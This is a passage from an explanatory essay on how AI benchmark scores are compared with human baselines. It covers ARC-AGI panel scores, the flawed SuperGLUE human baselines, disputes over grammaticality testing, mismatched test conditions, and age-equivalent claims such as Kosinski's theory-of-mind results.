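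A panel score is useful for checking the test. If two untrained people have solved a puzzle, it has a solution that people can find, unlike the impossible river crossings in Apple's study. But a panel score is a poor target for a single model, because no single person has to meet it. The essay's author knows of nobody who has scored 100% on the 120 hidden puzzles.

### A model between the two baselines

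Google's Gemini Deep Think scored 85% on ARC-AGI-2 in early 2026, and newer models have followed. Its score is well above the average person's 60% and well below the panel's 100%. Journalists could report that AI had overtaken people at these puzzles or that it still fell short, depending on which human score they used.

If the claim is about a typical person, the average human score is the better comparison. If people are scored as a panel, machines should be too. A 2020 contest on ARC-AGI-1 suggests how much this would raise the machines' score. The best single program solved 20% of the hidden puzzles, but all the programs together solved 49%, counting each puzzle that at least one of them solved.

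Even when models are compared with the average person, people can disagree about when a model passed that average. The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* reported that GPT-5.2 scored 75% when run in a harness from the company Poetiq. This was the first score above the human score of 60%, though apparently not on the official hidden puzzles. GPT-5.2 by itself scored 52.9%, which is below 60% but about equal to the essay's estimate for people.

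The 60% is also an imperfect measure of ability. Chollet and colleagues counted an attempt whenever someone looked at a puzzle for more than five seconds. The volunteers had a fixed time and earned money per solution, so it made sense to skip puzzles that looked hard, and many of those skips must have counted as failures. ARC Prize also admits that some puzzles are ambiguous on purpose, which is one reason everyone gets two tries. People who failed these may have found a valid rule that wasn't the intended one.

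The share of people who would score above 85% on the same puzzles would be more informative. Researchers could estimate it by applying item response theory to the individual results ARC Prize has released, even though different volunteers tried different puzzles. For its next benchmark, ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize at least changed the human reference from the second-best player to the median player, as *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains.

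### Half a point above the human baseline

Doubtful human baselines predate this dispute. SuperGLUE, a 2019 collection of language-understanding tasks, came with human scores. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) recorded that Microsoft's DeBERTa model had scored 90.3, above the human average of 89.8, but cautioned that this did not mean the model beat people on every task.

In *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (NLU is natural-language understanding), Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues (2023) examined where the human scores came from. Models had taken the whole test, but on six of the ten tasks people had answered only 100 items per task. For one of these tasks, that was 3% of the test. A score near 90% on 100 items has a margin of error of about six points either way. Averaging over all the tasks narrows this margin, though probably not to half a point.

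The method of calculating the human score also varied by task. One task used the average of several people's scores, while seven others used a majority vote of five people. If five people each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 80% of the time, independently of each other, their average score is 80%, but their majority vote is right 94% of the time. In this example, the choice of method alone changes the human baseline by 14 points.

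Pay ranged from $3.60 to $23.75 an hour, and some tasks had no recorded rate. Poorly paid people may not have tried hard. Some answer keys were also wrong. In one reading exercise about what changes an object's motion, the key marked "mass of the object" as true and "the object's mass" as false. As with SWE-bench Verified, such errors can favour a model over a careful reader.

Declerck and colleagues concluded that there was no real evidence of superhuman language understanding, but that they couldn't claim the opposite either, because nobody had run the comparison properly. The models they discussed are long out of date, but their criticism of the human scores doesn't depend on which model is compared with them.

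### What a baseline has to report

*A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance* (Cowley, Natter and colleagues, 2022) had reported similar gaps a year earlier. Some of the studies behind SuperGLUE left out how many people took part, how the researchers recruited them, or how much their scores varied. One well-known claim that a program had surpassed people at classifying images relied on a single human annotator.

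The three principles of their framework are to account for how people and algorithms differ, to give both the same or closely matched trials, and to follow the normal practice of experimental psychology. The third includes choosing participants for a reason. Depending on the question, participants might be novices, experts or a mixture, but they should never be members of the research team, who already have ideas about how to do the task.

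Cowley and colleagues tried this in a study of learning from one example. They invented meaningless computer-generated objects so that every participant would be a novice. The 134 participants saw five examples from each of five classes and one example from a sixth, then sorted new objects. On hard trials, an image-recognition network did better than people on the classes with five examples (79.6% against 71.9%) and far worse on the class with one (36.7% against 70.4%). A single combined score would have hidden both results. The network is old, but the design would still work today.

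In the largest review of the problem, *Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency* (2025), Wei and colleagues drew up a checklist for designing, carrying out and reporting human baselines, and used it to examine 115 baselines from evaluations of general-purpose AI models. They concluded that the methods were not rigorous or well documented enough to support firm claims about differences between people and models, including claims that a model is "superhuman".

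The reporting standard *STREAM (ChemBio)* requires developers to justify a human score that is neither an average nor the same measure as the model's score. Developers who give no human baseline must explain why one would be inappropriate or impractical. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) checked spring 2025 reports by three leading developers against this standard. Each developer gave some of the recommended details, but inconsistently, and a few details were missing from all the reports.

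### The idealised human

Many comparisons have no measured human score, so critics rely on their own picture of how people think. The philosopher Buckner calls the resulting bias "anthropofabulation" in *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligences*, having first used the word for research on animals. People with this bias recognise an ability only in its human form and exaggerate how well humans do. They trust introspection, so they believe that they reason calmly and know why they do things.

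In some studies comparing apes with humans, the human participants sat on a familiar caregiver's lap, while the chimpanzees faced strangers of another species from behind Plexiglas. Researchers could overlook this difference because they assumed that human performance didn't depend on such help.

Buckner re-examines three criticisms of neural networks, mostly the image classifiers and game-playing programs of the 2010s. One is that networks need far too much data. AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, learned from 160,000 recorded games and over 100 million games against itself. Lee could not have played more than 50,000 games in his life.

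Buckner replies that we undercount human experience when we treat a baby's ten minutes with a new toy as one example. If the baby takes in ten to twelve images a second, she gets 6,000 to 7,200 views, and her brain may replay them many times during sleep. He arrives at tens of thousands of examples.

This count is generous, because thousands of views of one toy carry much less information than thousands of photographs of different toys. Networks also go over the same images repeatedly in training, so if replay counts for the baby, it should count for them too. The reply doesn't help much with Go either, since Lee would have had to replay each of his games in his head about two thousand times to match AlphaGo's amount of practice.

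Buckner's point about practice is stronger. The adults who impress critics by copying an unfamiliar written character after seeing it once have been reading and writing for decades. It would be fairer to compare an untrained network with someone who had never held a pen.

The second criticism concerns images that fool a network but not a person. Buckner uses the experiments by Elsayed and by Zhou and Firestone described earlier to argue that the network's label may reflect what a picture looks like, while people report what they think it is. That is plausible for the cat that looked slightly doglike, but less so for a famous picture of a panda. After an invisible change to the picture, a network labelled it "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence, though people don't see a gibbon there even at a glance.

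For such cases, Buckner also replies that the network may be detecting patterns that our eyes miss but that help to identify animals in ordinary photographs. If so, the network isn't simply confused. But the label "panda" means what people mean by it, and a car that misreads a stop sign because of a sticker is dangerous whatever the explanation. Buckner accepts this practical risk, and his reply only weakens the inference that the network has learned nothing real.

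The third criticism is that nobody can tell why a network makes the decisions it does. Buckner answers that human decisions are opaque too. He separates explaining what caused a decision from justifying it, and cites research suggesting that people often make up their justifications afterwards. In one project, researchers recorded people explaining their moves aloud as they played the video game Frogger, then trained a program to give similar reasons for a network's moves. Listeners preferred these reasons to more accurate accounts of what had caused the moves.

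This is a good answer to anyone who says that people, unlike networks, can always explain themselves, but it doesn't help a patient who wants to know why a program rejected her for treatment. She needs a reliable explanation, even if a doctor might also have given her a bad one.

All three replies would be easier to judge if human performance were measured instead of assumed. Comparing a model with an imaginary perfect reasoner is unfair to the model, but comparing it with bored workers paid $3.60 an hour makes it look better than it should.

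### Children, adults, novices and experts

The right comparison group depends on the claim. IBM's Deep Blue played chess against Garry Kasparov to test whether a machine could beat the best player alive, so he alone was a sufficient baseline. A law firm that wants software to check contracts should compare it with lawyers who do that work, because the average adult would do badly and outperforming them would prove little.

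Novices are the right comparison when the claim is about coping with something new. They need to be new to the task itself, which is easy to arrange if the task is sorting invented objects but hard with familiar material such as text, because hardly any adult is a novice at reading.

Children are a useful comparison group when a test is too easy for adults. If nearly every adult gets every item right, the adult baseline shows only that a model scoring 60% is worse than adults. Children of different ages would score at different points below 100%, so the model's score could be compared with the score of each age group.

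Children are also the better group for claims about what people can do without schooling. Chollet and colleagues describe ARC puzzles as needing only innate human knowledge, such as a basic sense of number and the idea that objects persist. Their volunteers, however, had jobs and professional backgrounds, and most had presumably spent many years at school. Testing such a group can show that people can solve the puzzles, but not that the necessary knowledge is innate. Testing young children would help, although even a four-year-old has learned a great deal.

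Children are more likely than adults to misunderstand instructions or lose interest, so their scores may understate their competence more than adults' scores do. A model could then outscore six-year-olds because it is better at taking tests. It therefore helps to give adults the same items too. If adults also get an item wrong, its wording or answer key may be at fault.

### Which six-year-olds?

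"Children aged six to eight" can mean quite different groups. Suppose that on some test the average six-year-old scores 40%, the average seven-year-old 55% and the average eight-year-old 70%. A sample of ten six-year-olds, ten seven-year-olds and forty eight-year-olds would average 62.5%. If the numbers of six- and eight-year-olds were swapped, the average would be 47.5%. A model that scored 55% would be below the first group and above the second, though "aged six to eight" accurately describes both. Narrow age bands help, but even a single year is wide for small children, since a group of three-year-olds can include one who has just turned three and one who is about to turn four.

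Children of the same age can also differ in how much schooling they have had. Most six-year-olds in England have been at school for a year or more, while compulsory schooling in Finland starts at seven. On a test with written numbers, an English group might do better only because they have learned to read numerals at school. Researchers can separate the effects of age and schooling by comparing children born just before and just after the cut-off date for starting school, who are almost the same age but differ by a year of schooling.

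The same problem affects adults. Chen and colleagues tested undergraduates on puzzles based on things people are supposed to recognise, including buoyancy, gears and the Doppler effect. People who left school at twelve might well find the same puzzles much harder, and it would be odd to conclude that they were worse at analogies.

The same test item can be easier or harder depending on the language. In Mandarin, the word for eleven is literally "ten-one", while an English-speaking child has to learn "eleven" as a separate word. German speakers say "one-and-twenty" for 21, which makes it easy to write the digits in the wrong order. A counting test therefore measures knowledge of number words as well as understanding of number, and the balance between the two varies by language. Children tested in German and a model tested in English have not taken quite the same test.

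Children in different countries also differ in which objects they know from home and how used they are to answering a stranger's questions on a tablet. Children from a single school near a university may not be typical even of their own city, and testing more of them would make the average more precise but no more typical. Researchers who can't recruit more widely can still describe exactly whom they tested. For example, they could report that a model scored "below the average of 40 children aged 6 years 0 months to 6 years 11 months, from two schools in Leeds, tested in English." Readers can check a claim this specific, and another team can repeat the test elsewhere.

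## Which test conditions have to match?

The forty children in Leeds would score differently if the tester hurried them, skipped the practice items or let them try again. Conditions like these also affect a model's score. One unmatched condition can reverse the result of a comparison, as it did in a dispute over nested sentences.

### Nested sentences, with and without practice

In "The keys that the man near the cabinets holds are red", the verb "are" goes with "keys" and "holds" goes with "man", so one subject-verb pair sits inside another. Many linguists regard this kind of nesting, called recursion, as central to human language.

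Lakretz, Desbordes and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Transformers Perform Below Chance on Recursive Nested Constructions, Unlike Humans*, tested four sizes of GPT-2, a language model from 2019. A model read a sentence up to a verb and counted as right if it gave the correct form, "holds", a higher probability than the wrong form, "hold". When the subject and verb of the nested clause were next to each other, as in "the man holds", the models made almost no errors on that verb. When three words such as "near the cabinets" separated them, the models fell below chance in one condition, where the nested clause's subject was singular and the nouns before and after it were plural. In most of those sentences, they gave "hold" the higher probability.

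The human results came from an earlier experiment in Italian, described in *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans* (2020). Sixty-one psychology students each judged 540 sentences over two sessions. Each session began with 40 practice sentences covering every type in the test, and after each trial the students saw whether they had been right. Even so, they did only slightly better than chance on the hardest inner verbs (p = 0.028; guessing would produce a result this far from chance about 3% of the time). GPT-2 received no instructions, practice or feedback.

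*Language Models as Models of Language* describes how Lampinen (2023) gave Chinchilla, a newer model, some comparable preparation by putting several example sentences before each test sentence. Chinchilla then did better than the students, even in the hardest conditions. According to Millière and Rathkopf, it also handled deeper nesting than anyone had tested on people. Lampinen then reanalysed the students' answers and found that the students seemed to be near chance the first few times they met a difficult structure, even after the practice block.

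The examples are a more likely explanation for the improvement than Chinchilla's larger size. GPT-3 is also much larger than GPT-2, but without examples it scored no better than chance in the same condition.

The original comparison tested people who had practised against a model that hadn't. People and models both do badly without practice, though GPT-2 did worse than guessing, and both improve with it. When both have practised, Chinchilla scores higher than the students. This doesn't show that Chinchilla is better at grammar, because other conditions still differed. The students saw each word for a quarter of a second and couldn't look back, while a model has all the earlier words available. The students also had to watch for several kinds of error, while the model only had to choose between two verb forms.

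### The conditions one by one

Prior exposure to a type of test makes its instructions easier to follow. A model trained on thousands of published tests may recognise one from a single line, which a six-year-old can't do. But if the tester rephrases the question for a puzzled child, the child gets help that the model doesn't.

Practice items let the test-taker try the task before scoring begins, and worked examples show a solution. Both teach the format and sometimes the method, so if only one side gets them, the other is at a disadvantage. A long test also provides practice. Qiu, Duan and Cai (2024), in *Grammaticality Representation in ChatGPT as Compared to Linguists and Laypeople*, gave ChatGPT one item per session, while people worked through a survey of 50 and could get used to the task but also get tired of it.

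Test-takers learn from feedback during a test, as the Italian students probably did. How much they learn depends on the number of possible answers. Being told that an answer to a yes-or-no question is wrong reveals the right one, so a second attempt is worthless as evidence. The same feedback reveals very little in a puzzle with thousands of possible answers.

Extra attempts raise a score even without feedback if the tester keeps the best one. Some researchers instead repeat items to check whether the answers stay the same. *A suite of LMs comprehend puzzle statements as well as humans* (2025) did not repeat items because people's consistency depends on motivation, fatigue and whether they take the repetition as a sign of an error. When a model gets each repetition in a new conversation, its consistency depends on its temperature, a setting that controls how random its word choice is. A tester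 could make its answers perfectly consistent just by lowering the temperature.

The answer format can favour people or models even when both get the same instructions. *Multilingual Large Language Models do not comprehend all natural languages* (2026) asked both for one-word answers because models had done better that way in earlier tests. Answers such as "unclear" or "maybe" counted as wrong. This scoring penalises a careful person who notices an ambiguity and rewards a model that ignores it.

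The sensory channel matters when a child sees a picture and a text-only model gets a description of it. A description such as "a cup behind a box" gives the model the objects and their positions, which the child has to work out from the picture. But typing out a coloured grid as rows of digits can put the model at a disadvantage, because squares that touch vertically end up far apart in the text.

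Time limits are hard to match because a model's speed depends on the computer it runs on. The nearest equivalent to thinking time is the amount of working a model is allowed to write before it answers. The Italian students had a second and a half to respond once the answer panel appeared, so a model allowed to write pages of working would have an unfair advantage over them. The comparison would favour people if they had an hour and the model had to answer immediately.

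A fair comparison also has to account for memory and tools. A model can reread its instructions, while a child has to remember what the tester said. A model can also use its written working as scrap paper, so a person doing the same problem should have paper too. Calculators and code are harder to match because they can do part of the task.

### Why weaker models lose more

Many of these differences matter because they change the auxiliary task demands, the parts of a test that don't belong to the ability being tested. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, measured how much such demands cost. They tested four abilities, each in a harder and an easier way:

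| Ability | Harder way of asking | Easier way of asking |
|---|---|---|
| Completing a pattern in a grid of digits | The model writes the missing digits | Compare the probabilities it gives to a fixed set of answers |
| Resisting a tempting wrong answer | The model writes its answer | Compare the probabilities of the right and the tempting answer |
| Predicting the last word of a passage | Ask which word is likely to come next | Read off the probability of the right word directly |
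| Recognising a grammatical sentence | Ask which of two sentences is more correct | Compare the probabilities of the two sentences |

In an item of the second kind, a chair and a coat together cost $13, and the chair costs $10 more than the coat. The tempting answer for the price of the coat is $3, but the correct answer is $1.50.

Hu and Frank tested 13 open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network. The easier way of testing generally gave better results. They called the difference the "demand gap", and it was usually largest for the smallest models. For the tasks scored right or wrong, they measured the gap in log odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the share of correct answers. On this scale, a rise from 90% to 97% is larger than a rise from 60% to 80%, so the gap doesn't shrink just because large models are already close to 100%.

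Small models lose more points than large ones when a test also requires them to understand the question, as an invented example shows. Suppose a small model can recognise the grammatical sentence in 80% of pairs, but understands the question only half the time and otherwise guesses. It will score 0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 50% = 65%. A large model that recognises 90% and understands the question 95% of the time will score 88%. Their scores differ by 23 points, although their ability to recognise grammatical sentences differs by only 10.

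The same thing happened during training. Hu and Frank tested OLMo 7B on the digit patterns and word prediction at ten stages of its training, and the easier way of asking revealed both abilities earlier. Someone who used only the harder way would have concluded that the model developed these abilities later than it did.

The link between model size and the demand gap was statistically significant for three of the four abilities, though only barely for grammar (p = 0.046). It was not significant for the problems with tempting answers, where the larger models strongly preferred the tempting answer. The Pythia models mostly didn't show the pattern. All 13 models are now old, and they were base models, without the training in answering questions that chatbots receive. Being asked in words should lower a current chatbot's score much less, although it may still lower a small model's score a good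 deal.

### How psychologists simplify tasks for children

Hu and Frank took their idea from research on children, whose ability to produce a word or phrase tends to lag behind their ability to understand it. Infants of six to nine months can't name a picture, but they will look towards a familiar object when they hear its name. Experimenters therefore measure where infants look instead of asking them to speak, much as Hu and Frank compared probabilities instead of asking a model to write an answer.

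Limited memory and self-control can also hide what a child knows. In a standard false-belief test, a character puts a toy in a basket and leaves, and someone moves the toy to a box. The tester asks where the character will look for it. A three-year-old who says "in the box" may not understand that people can have false beliefs, or she may understand this but be unable to stop herself from naming the toy's real location.

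Hu and Frank recommend simplifying a task only in ways that leave the tested ability unchanged. For example, replacing a long word problem with a plain sum removes the reading but keeps the arithmetic the same, whereas using smaller numbers makes the arithmetic itself easier. But even such a change can make a test too simple, so that a child or model can pass without the ability being tested. In a false-belief test, a child may look at the basket only because the toy was there first, and in a grammar test, a model may prefer one sentence over another for reasons other than grammar.

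### Asking a model, or reading its probabilities

Dentella, Günther and Leivada (2023) started a dispute over this last possibility with *Systematic testing of three Language Models reveals low language accuracy*. They asked three OpenAI models whether each of 80 sentences was grammatically correct, presenting each sentence ten times. The sentences covered eight features of English, and half were grammatical. The two older models, davinci2 and davinci3, were right 59.0% and 55.6% of the time, and ChatGPT 57.0%. The models also tended to say yes. Davinci3 did so 89.1% of the time, so it was nearly always right about the grammatical sentences and nearly always wrong about the others. The researchers also tested 80 people and reported that they did far better.

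Hu, Mahowald and colleagues (2024), in *Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions*, replied that this tested whether a model knows what "grammatically correct" means as well as whether it knows grammar. They paired each sentence with one that differed only in the feature at issue, and checked which of the two davinci2 and davinci3 gave a higher probability. The models that had scored below 60% when asked whether sentences were grammatically correct were now always or nearly always right on every feature but one. The exception was sentences with clauses nested in the middle, like "The prize that the singer who the hotel had booked won was fake." People had scored only 47.1% on those sentences.

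Leivada, Günther and Dentella (2024), in *Reply to Hu et al*, objected that Hu and colleagues had applied different standards to people and models. People had judged single sentences, while the models had the advantage of being tested on pairs. Leivada and colleagues argued that if probability reflects grammar, a probability cut-off should separate good sentences from bad ones. The best cut-off they could find sorted only 60% of sentences correctly for davinci2 and 58% for davinci3, about as well as the models had done when asked to judge the sentences.

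*What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* (2025) explains why both results can be true. A sentence's probability depends on how likely its message is as well as on its grammar. Suppose an everyday message has a log probability of −10, a very unusual one has −30, and a grammatical error lowers either by 5. The everyday sentence then scores −10 without the error and −15 with it, and the unusual sentence scores −30 and −35. The grammatical version is more probable in both pairs, but no cut-off separates the grammatical sentences from the ungrammatical ones, because the everyday sentence with an error is far more probable than the unusual one without. We should therefore expect a poor result with a cut-off even from a model that never gets the grammar wrong.

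This answers the argument about the cut-off, but preferring the right sentence in a pair is still a low standard. *Large Language Models as Proxies for Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition* (2025) calls it "extremely lenient" because even the smallest preference counts as success. Leivada and colleagues are also right that the human and model tests were different. Researchers can't directly measure the probabilities a person assigns to sentences, but they can ask people to choose between two sentences, as the makers of BLiMP, a benchmark of such pairs, did in 2020. According to *Language Models as Models of Language*, individual people agreed with the answer key 88.6% of the time, while GPT-2, the best model overall, scored 81.5%. The test conditions for people and models matched more closely in this comparison than in either side's comparison in the later dispute.

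Hu and colleagues also found that people had pressed one of two keys, C for correct or N for not correct, while the models had answered freely. When the models got exactly the same instructions as people, the tendency to say yes disappeared in all but davinci2. Both davinci models still scored near chance, but GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 did better than people. Some of the test sentences were already public by then, so the models may have been trained on them.

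The answer key was also open to question. It counted "Gary still perhaps drives to work" as ungrammatical, although 43% of participants accepted it. Dentella and colleagues treated such answers as performance errors, but Hu and colleagues argued that English speakers really differ in which sentences they find grammatical.

### Later tests of grammar

*Language in Vivo vs. in Silico* (2024) repeated the questioning with newer models, and ChatGPT-4 scored 80% against 76% for people. But it beat people only on the grammatical sentences, and its answers varied more than theirs when the testers repeated a question. So the original finding that models can't do this task was already out of date, but the finding about stability still held for ChatGPT-4.

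The two ways of testing still measure different things. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) compared them in 21 open models and concluded that a model's answers to questions about grammar shouldn't be equated with its knowledge of grammar. *MultiBLiMP 1.0* (2025), a set of sentence pairs in many languages, uses probabilities but notes that researchers disagree about how best to test models trained to follow instructions.

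Because speakers disagree, sentence pairs need to be checked with native speakers. This is slow and expensive, so researchers are tempted to let language models do it. *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026) examined this practice using 348 English pairs, each judged by about 20 people, and 1,693 Quebec French pairs, each judged by 12. It found that the resulting test is easier for models. If models decide which items are valid, they may tend to reject the ones on which they differ from people.

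### Two forms of anthropocentric bias

Millière and Rathkopf would call it anthropocentric bias to conclude from davinci3's bad answers that it lacked grammar. Anthropocentric bias means judging models by human standards without a good reason. The first of the two forms they describe, auxiliary oversight, is assuming that a model lacks an ability because it failed a test, without considering other possible causes.

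Besides auxiliary task demands, Millière and Rathkopf name two causes of poor performance. One is too little computation. An experimental model had to fill the gap in a sentence about someone who needed larger jars because "the ___ were too big". It preferred "jars" after a few rounds of internal processing but switched to the right answer, "glow sticks", after more. The other cause is interference between two processes in the same network. Small networks learning a kind of addition that wraps round, like hours on a clock, had already formed a general method, but memorised answers still interfered with it. Their scores improved once further training had removed the memorised answers.

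The second form, mechanistic chauvinism, is denying that a model has an ability because it works differently from a person. For example, it would be a mistake to say that Claude can't really add because its method is unfamiliar, unless that method failed on new sums.

Millière and Rathkopf accept that researchers have to start from human abilities, but want them used as a guide to what to look for, not as a list of requirements. A critic might object that human thought is the only reasonable standard, since it is the only undisputed example of thinking in language and models learn from human text. Millière and Rathkopf's approach is sensible if the claim is that a model can do something, but a claim that the model does it as people do requires its process to match the human one.

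### Prompts tuned until the model succeeds

Researchers trying to avoid auxiliary oversight can easily make the opposite mistake. If a model fails, they rewrite the prompt, add an example, ask it to show its working and try again until it succeeds, while the people they compare it with read one set of instructions and take the test once.

Reporting the best of many prompts can produce a large gain by luck alone. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of getting each of 100 items right, whatever the prompt. A tester who tries 20 prompts and reports the best result can expect a score of about 69%, if the runs are independent. On new items, the expected score with that prompt would still be 60%. Testers can avoid this problem by choosing the prompt on one set of items and reporting the score on another.

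Using new test items doesn't make a comparison fair if the prompt teaches the model the ability being tested. *Explain-then-Process* (2025) puts an explanation of the relevant grammar into the prompt before the model chooses between two sentences. This is a reasonable way to make a model more useful, but it would be unfair to compare the model's scores with those of people who judged the same pairs without the explanation.

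Some prompt tuning is fair, because psychologists also try out their instructions on a few people and rewrite whatever causes confusion before the real study. Researchers should be able to do the same pilot work for models, as long as they set a limit in advance on the number of revisions for both the prompts and the human instructions. Lampinen's examples are easier to defend than an open-ended search for a better prompt, because they were meant to match preparation that the people had already received.

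### Help that reveals the same amount

Help given to human learners and AI models must reveal the same things about the answers, but its form may differ. Identical materials don't work for everyone, since a four-year-old can't use a page of written instructions and a model that only reads text can't use a demonstration with wooden blocks. Instead, the child can watch someone solve an example with blocks, and the model can read a description of the same solution.

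The rule allows extra help with the format for whoever needs it. A child may need three reminders to point at only one picture, and a model may need to be told twice to reply with a single letter, but neither reminder reveals the answer. To check that both have understood the format, the tester can add items that use it but require hardly any of the ability being tested. Dentella and colleagues had two such items for people, "The new door is red" and "Red is new door the", and excluded 14 participants who got either wrong at least once. They had no similar check for models, and excluding confused people but not confused models favours the people.

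The rule permits reading off a model's probabilities because doing so gives the model no information. It does give the tester a more sensitive measure, so people should be tested with the most sensitive measure available for them, such as choosing between two sentences. An explanation of the grammar, however, could help someone who didn't know it, so either both the model and the people should get one or neither should.

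When it isn't clear how much a hint reveals, researchers can adapt the model's extra help for people and give it to half of them. If that half scores higher, the original comparison was unfair to people. Researchers can also check help that only people received by giving it to the model, which is roughly what Lampinen's experiment did.

### A calculator or a code tool

Whether a calculator is fair help depends on the ability being tested. If a test measures whether an eight-year-old and a model can multiply, neither should have one. Both may use one if the test measures whether they can work out which calculation a word problem calls for, because a calculator doesn't help with that. A child who can't work a calculator could get the same help by telling an adult which calculation to do and having the adult give her the result without comment.

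Access to code is harder to match because a program can do much more than arithmetic. In the letter puzzles with a shuffled alphabet, Webb and colleagues wanted the model to have a code tool so that it could count positions. Millière and Rathkopf point out that people have to count too, but may find it easier, especially if they can look back at the printed alphabet. A tool that only reports a letter's position would therefore be a fair equivalent to the printed alphabet. But a full programming environment would also let the model test hundreds of possible rules against the examples, and the puzzle is meant to test the ability to find the rule. The same concern applies if a model is allowed to run Python on the pictures in a visual test such as BabyVision.

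The Tower of Hanoi is the hardest case for the rule. A model with a code tool can solve it by writing a short program. The equivalent for a child would be an adult who carries out any procedure she describes, exactly and without comment. She would get no more information from the adult than the model gets from the code tool. But she would have to put a complete procedure into words, which she may not be able to do even if she can solve the puzzle with her hands, so equal help would still leave her with a larger auxiliary demand.

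No single condition is fair to both the child and the model here, so the tester needs two. In the first, the child moves the discs and the model gives its moves one at a time, and both see the position after every move. In the second, both describe a procedure for someone or something else to carry out. If the model did better than the child only in the second condition, the report could say that it was better at stating the method but not at carrying it out.

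## What does it mean to say a model performs like a six-year-old?

Describing a model's score as an age can mislead even when the test conditions match. *Theory of Mind May Have Spontaneously Emerged in Large Language Models* (Kosinski, 2023) reported that OpenAI's davinci-003 handled stories about other people's false beliefs "at the level of seven-year-olds." After Kosinski revised the stories and the scoring, the same model did worse than the average three-year-old.

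### How a score becomes an age

To work out age equivalents, a test's publisher gives the test to a large sample of children of each age, finds the typical score for each age (usually the median), and draws a smooth curve through these points. A child's age equivalent is the age at which the curve reaches her score. Here are invented figures for a test with 40 items:

| Age | Typical score |
|---|---|
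| 4 | 10 |
| 5 | 18 |
| 6 | 24 |
| 7 | 28 |
| 8 | 30 |
| 9 | 31 |

On a test where six-year-olds average 24, anyone who scores 24 has an age equivalent of six. Children improve quickly when they are small and then level off, so one more right answer adds about six weeks to the age equivalent between the ages of four and five, but a whole year between eight and nine. If nine-year-olds and adults both average 31, the typical adult has an age equivalent of nine.

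Age equivalents also hide how much children of the same age differ. Suppose the scores of seven-year-olds have a standard deviation of 5, so about two thirds of them are within 5 points of the average. A seven-year-old who scores 31 then has the age equivalent of a nine-year-old, yet more than a quarter of her classmates do as well or better. Psychologists therefore usually prefer to compare a child with others of her own age, using a percentile or the number of standard deviations from the average. A model has no age, so the researcher has to choose an age group, and the same score can look impressive or poor depending on which one they choose.

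### The same total from different items

A total also doesn't show which items a test-taker got right. The Rasch model, the simplest in item response theory, makes this problem precise. If a test-taker has ability θ and an item has difficulty δ, the chance of a right answer is

P(correct) = e^(θ−δ) / (1 + e^(θ−δ))

If ability θ equals difficulty δ, the chance of success is 50%. The difference θ − δ is the log odds of success, the same measure Hu and Frank used for the demand gap. Unlike a year of age equivalent, a unit of ability means the same thing across the scale, because each extra unit multiplies the odds of success by about 2.7.

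A child with θ = 1 passes an item of difficulty 0 with probability 0.73 and an item of difficulty 2 with probability 0.27. Suppose a model has the reverse pattern:

| Test-taker | Item of difficulty 0 | Item of difficulty 2 | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child | 0.73 | 0.27 | 1 |
| AI model | 0.27 | 0.73 | 1 |

Their expected totals are the same, but no single ability value θ describes the AI model. Its result on the easy item implies a θ of −1, and its result on the hard item implies a θ of 3.

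If the Rasch formula holds, a test-taker's total score contains all the information the test gives about their ability. Researchers can check whether it holds for a particular test-taker. The formula predicts that 88% of people who get exactly one of these two items right will get the easy one, whatever their ability. Under the formula, a test-taker who gets exactly one item right in each of five such pairs has about a one in 40,000 chance of getting the hard one every time. If that happens, the total score and any age based on it are misleading.

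### Kosinski's false-belief stories

Theory of mind is the ability to work out what other people know, want and believe. Psychologists often test for it in children with false-belief tasks, like the one with the toy in the basket. In the revised version of *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks*, Kosinski (2023) gave 11 models 40 false-belief tasks. A research assistant who didn't know the hypothesis wrote the tasks for the study.

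In half of the tasks, a character finds a container with a misleading label. For example, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and doesn't look inside. The other half have the same plot as the toy test. In one, John leaves his cat in a basket and goes to school, and Mark moves it to a box. The model had to complete one sentence about the real situation and another about the character's belief, such as where John will look for the cat.

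A model could pass such stories by assuming the character is always wrong. Kosinski therefore added three true-belief controls to each task: nearly identical stories in which the character is right. In Sam's case, she opens the bag, the label is correct, or a cousin tells her what is inside. He also reversed all four stories, for example by putting chocolate in a bag labelled "popcorn". Each task then had eight stories with two questions per story, and a model got credit only if it answered all 16 correctly.

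The revisions greatly changed the results:

| Model | First version | Revised stories with controls |
|---|---|---|
| davinci-002 | 70%, like six-year-olds | 5% |
| davinci-003 | 90%, like seven-year-olds | 20%, below three-year-olds |
| GPT-4 | 95% | 75%, like six-year-olds |

The ages come from comparing the models' scores with children's average scores in a meta-analysis of 178 studies. Kosinski tested no children himself, and notes that his scoring was stricter than is usual in studies of people. By the p^k formula, a child who answers each belief question correctly 75% of the time would get all eight right only 10% of the time. Requiring all eight would lower the score much less for a child who either fully understands false beliefs or doesn't understand them at all. Without testing children on these tasks, we can't tell how much this rule would lower the six-year-olds' average.

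GPT-4 may therefore have done better than a six-year-old would on the same test. But the claim that it performs like a six-year-old rests on results from two different tests. Children often see such stories acted out with dolls or puppets, while GPT-4 read them as text and had probably read many others like them.

GPT-4's overall score of 75% also combines 90% on tasks with misleading labels and 60% on tasks with moved objects. In Kosinski's summary of the first version, a score of 40% matched children aged three and a half, 70% matched six-year-olds, and 90% matched seven-year-olds. On that scale, GPT-4 performed like a seven-year-old on the label tasks and like a child of about five on the moved-object tasks.

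### Ullman's altered stories

Kosinski's first version had no true-belief controls, and in 2023 the psychologist Tomer Ullman showed why it needed them by altering details in the stories so that the correct answer changed. In one altered story, the popcorn bag was transparent plastic, so Sam could see the popcorn. According to *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-3.5 passed many of the original stories but got the character's belief wrong in the altered ones. In the transparent-bag story, it still answered that Sam believed the bag contained chocolate.

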